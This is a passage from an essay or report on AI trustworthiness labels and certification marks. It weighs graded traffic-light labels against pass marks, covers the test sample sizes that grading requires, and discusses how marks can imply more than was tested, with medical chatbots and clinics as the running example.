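Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label, with red, yellow or green for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with the grade, as did the price people were willing to pay. Advertising slogans made no difference. People who knew less about AI, and presumably needed the label most, distinguished less sharply between red and green.

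Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer sees this as a reason to prefer grades to a pass mark. When a product has no pass mark, people cannot tell whether it failed or its maker never applied, whereas a graded scheme gives even bad products a label.

A traffic-light label works only if it is compulsory. If it is voluntary and buyers treat unlabelled products as yellow, companies with red grades do better by hiding them, so red labels would disappear. If buyers instead assumed the worst about unlabelled products, any company with a yellow grade would gain by displaying it, and eventually only red products would be unlabelled. Restaurants in Wales have to display their food hygiene ratings for this sort of reason, whereas restaurants in England can choose not to.

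Grades also require more precise tests than pass marks do. Suppose a chatbot gets an A if it misses under 1% of emergencies in a test, a B from 1% to just under 2%, and a C from 2% to just under 3%. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 1.5% should get a B, but in a test with 400 emergencies it would get one only about 60% of the time. With 2,000 emergencies, it would get a B more than 90% of the time. A certifier that can't run the larger test should use fewer grades.

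Another problem with a single grade for trustworthiness is that it combines different criteria. Pfeuffer's labels combined seven, and nobody told the participants how. In a real scheme, good documentation could make up for bad advice, as it could with VDE's averaged grades. For our clinic, a pass mark with one figure beside it, such as "missed 6 of 400 emergencies, March 2026", would be more useful than a green light. It would be as precise as a grade, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh privacy against missed heart attacks.

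### Does a mark promise too much?

The main objection to marks is that people take them to cover more than the assessor tested. This happened with WebTrust, an early seal that accountants awarded to online shops for sound business and security practices. A 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, cited by Tausch and colleagues, found that consumers who saw the seal also expected better products.

The Swiss label shows how the same thing could happen with AI. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Some of the 12 people interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues pointed out that it included no measure of accuracy, and feared that it could create "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but average trust rose for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, where accuracy is very important. The names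 of the criteria can also mislead. After reading the definitions, 11 of the 12 interviewees indicated that the one for "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction".

More text on a label doesn't necessarily make it more useful. In experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, the longer label raised trust more than the simple one, although it added only the names of seven requirements, not test results. A company that wanted to gain trust with little effort could list as many principles as would fit on the label.

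A certification mark is arguably meant to make people somewhat less vigilant. A patient who examined a certified chatbot as suspiciously as an uncertified one would gain nothing from the certificate, and people would otherwise rely on brand names and polished websites, which are often less informative. This argument holds only when the mark covers what people have stopped checking. A data protection certificate, for example, does not justify a patient's relaxing about a chatbot's medical advice.

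Another reply is that certifiers can state the scope on the mark. The robo-advisor study suggests that people do notice this, since a certificate that frankly described its limits didn't raise their trust. But companies pay for marks that win customers, and a franker mark may win fewer, so a certifier that competes for clients will be tempted to put the limits in a separate document. Few customers would look for it, since most people in the Thinks Insight & Strategy focus groups said that knowing a product was certified would be enough for them.

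A certification scheme could therefore set a minimum scope. A medical chatbot would get no mark unless the assessor had tested its advice, however well the company protected its data. Companies could still send their other certificates to clinics and insurers, whose staff have time to read them. Some deserving companies would go without a mark, but the scheme would rely less on patients reading small print. The experiment with the flattering chatbot gives little reason to think that small print would protect them.

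Clinics can also act for their patients when a chatbot loses its certificate. A clinic's contract could require the company to report the loss within a day, and the booking page could then send patients to a nurse instead. Patients would stop relying on the chatbot soon after it lost its certificate, even if they had never noticed the mark.
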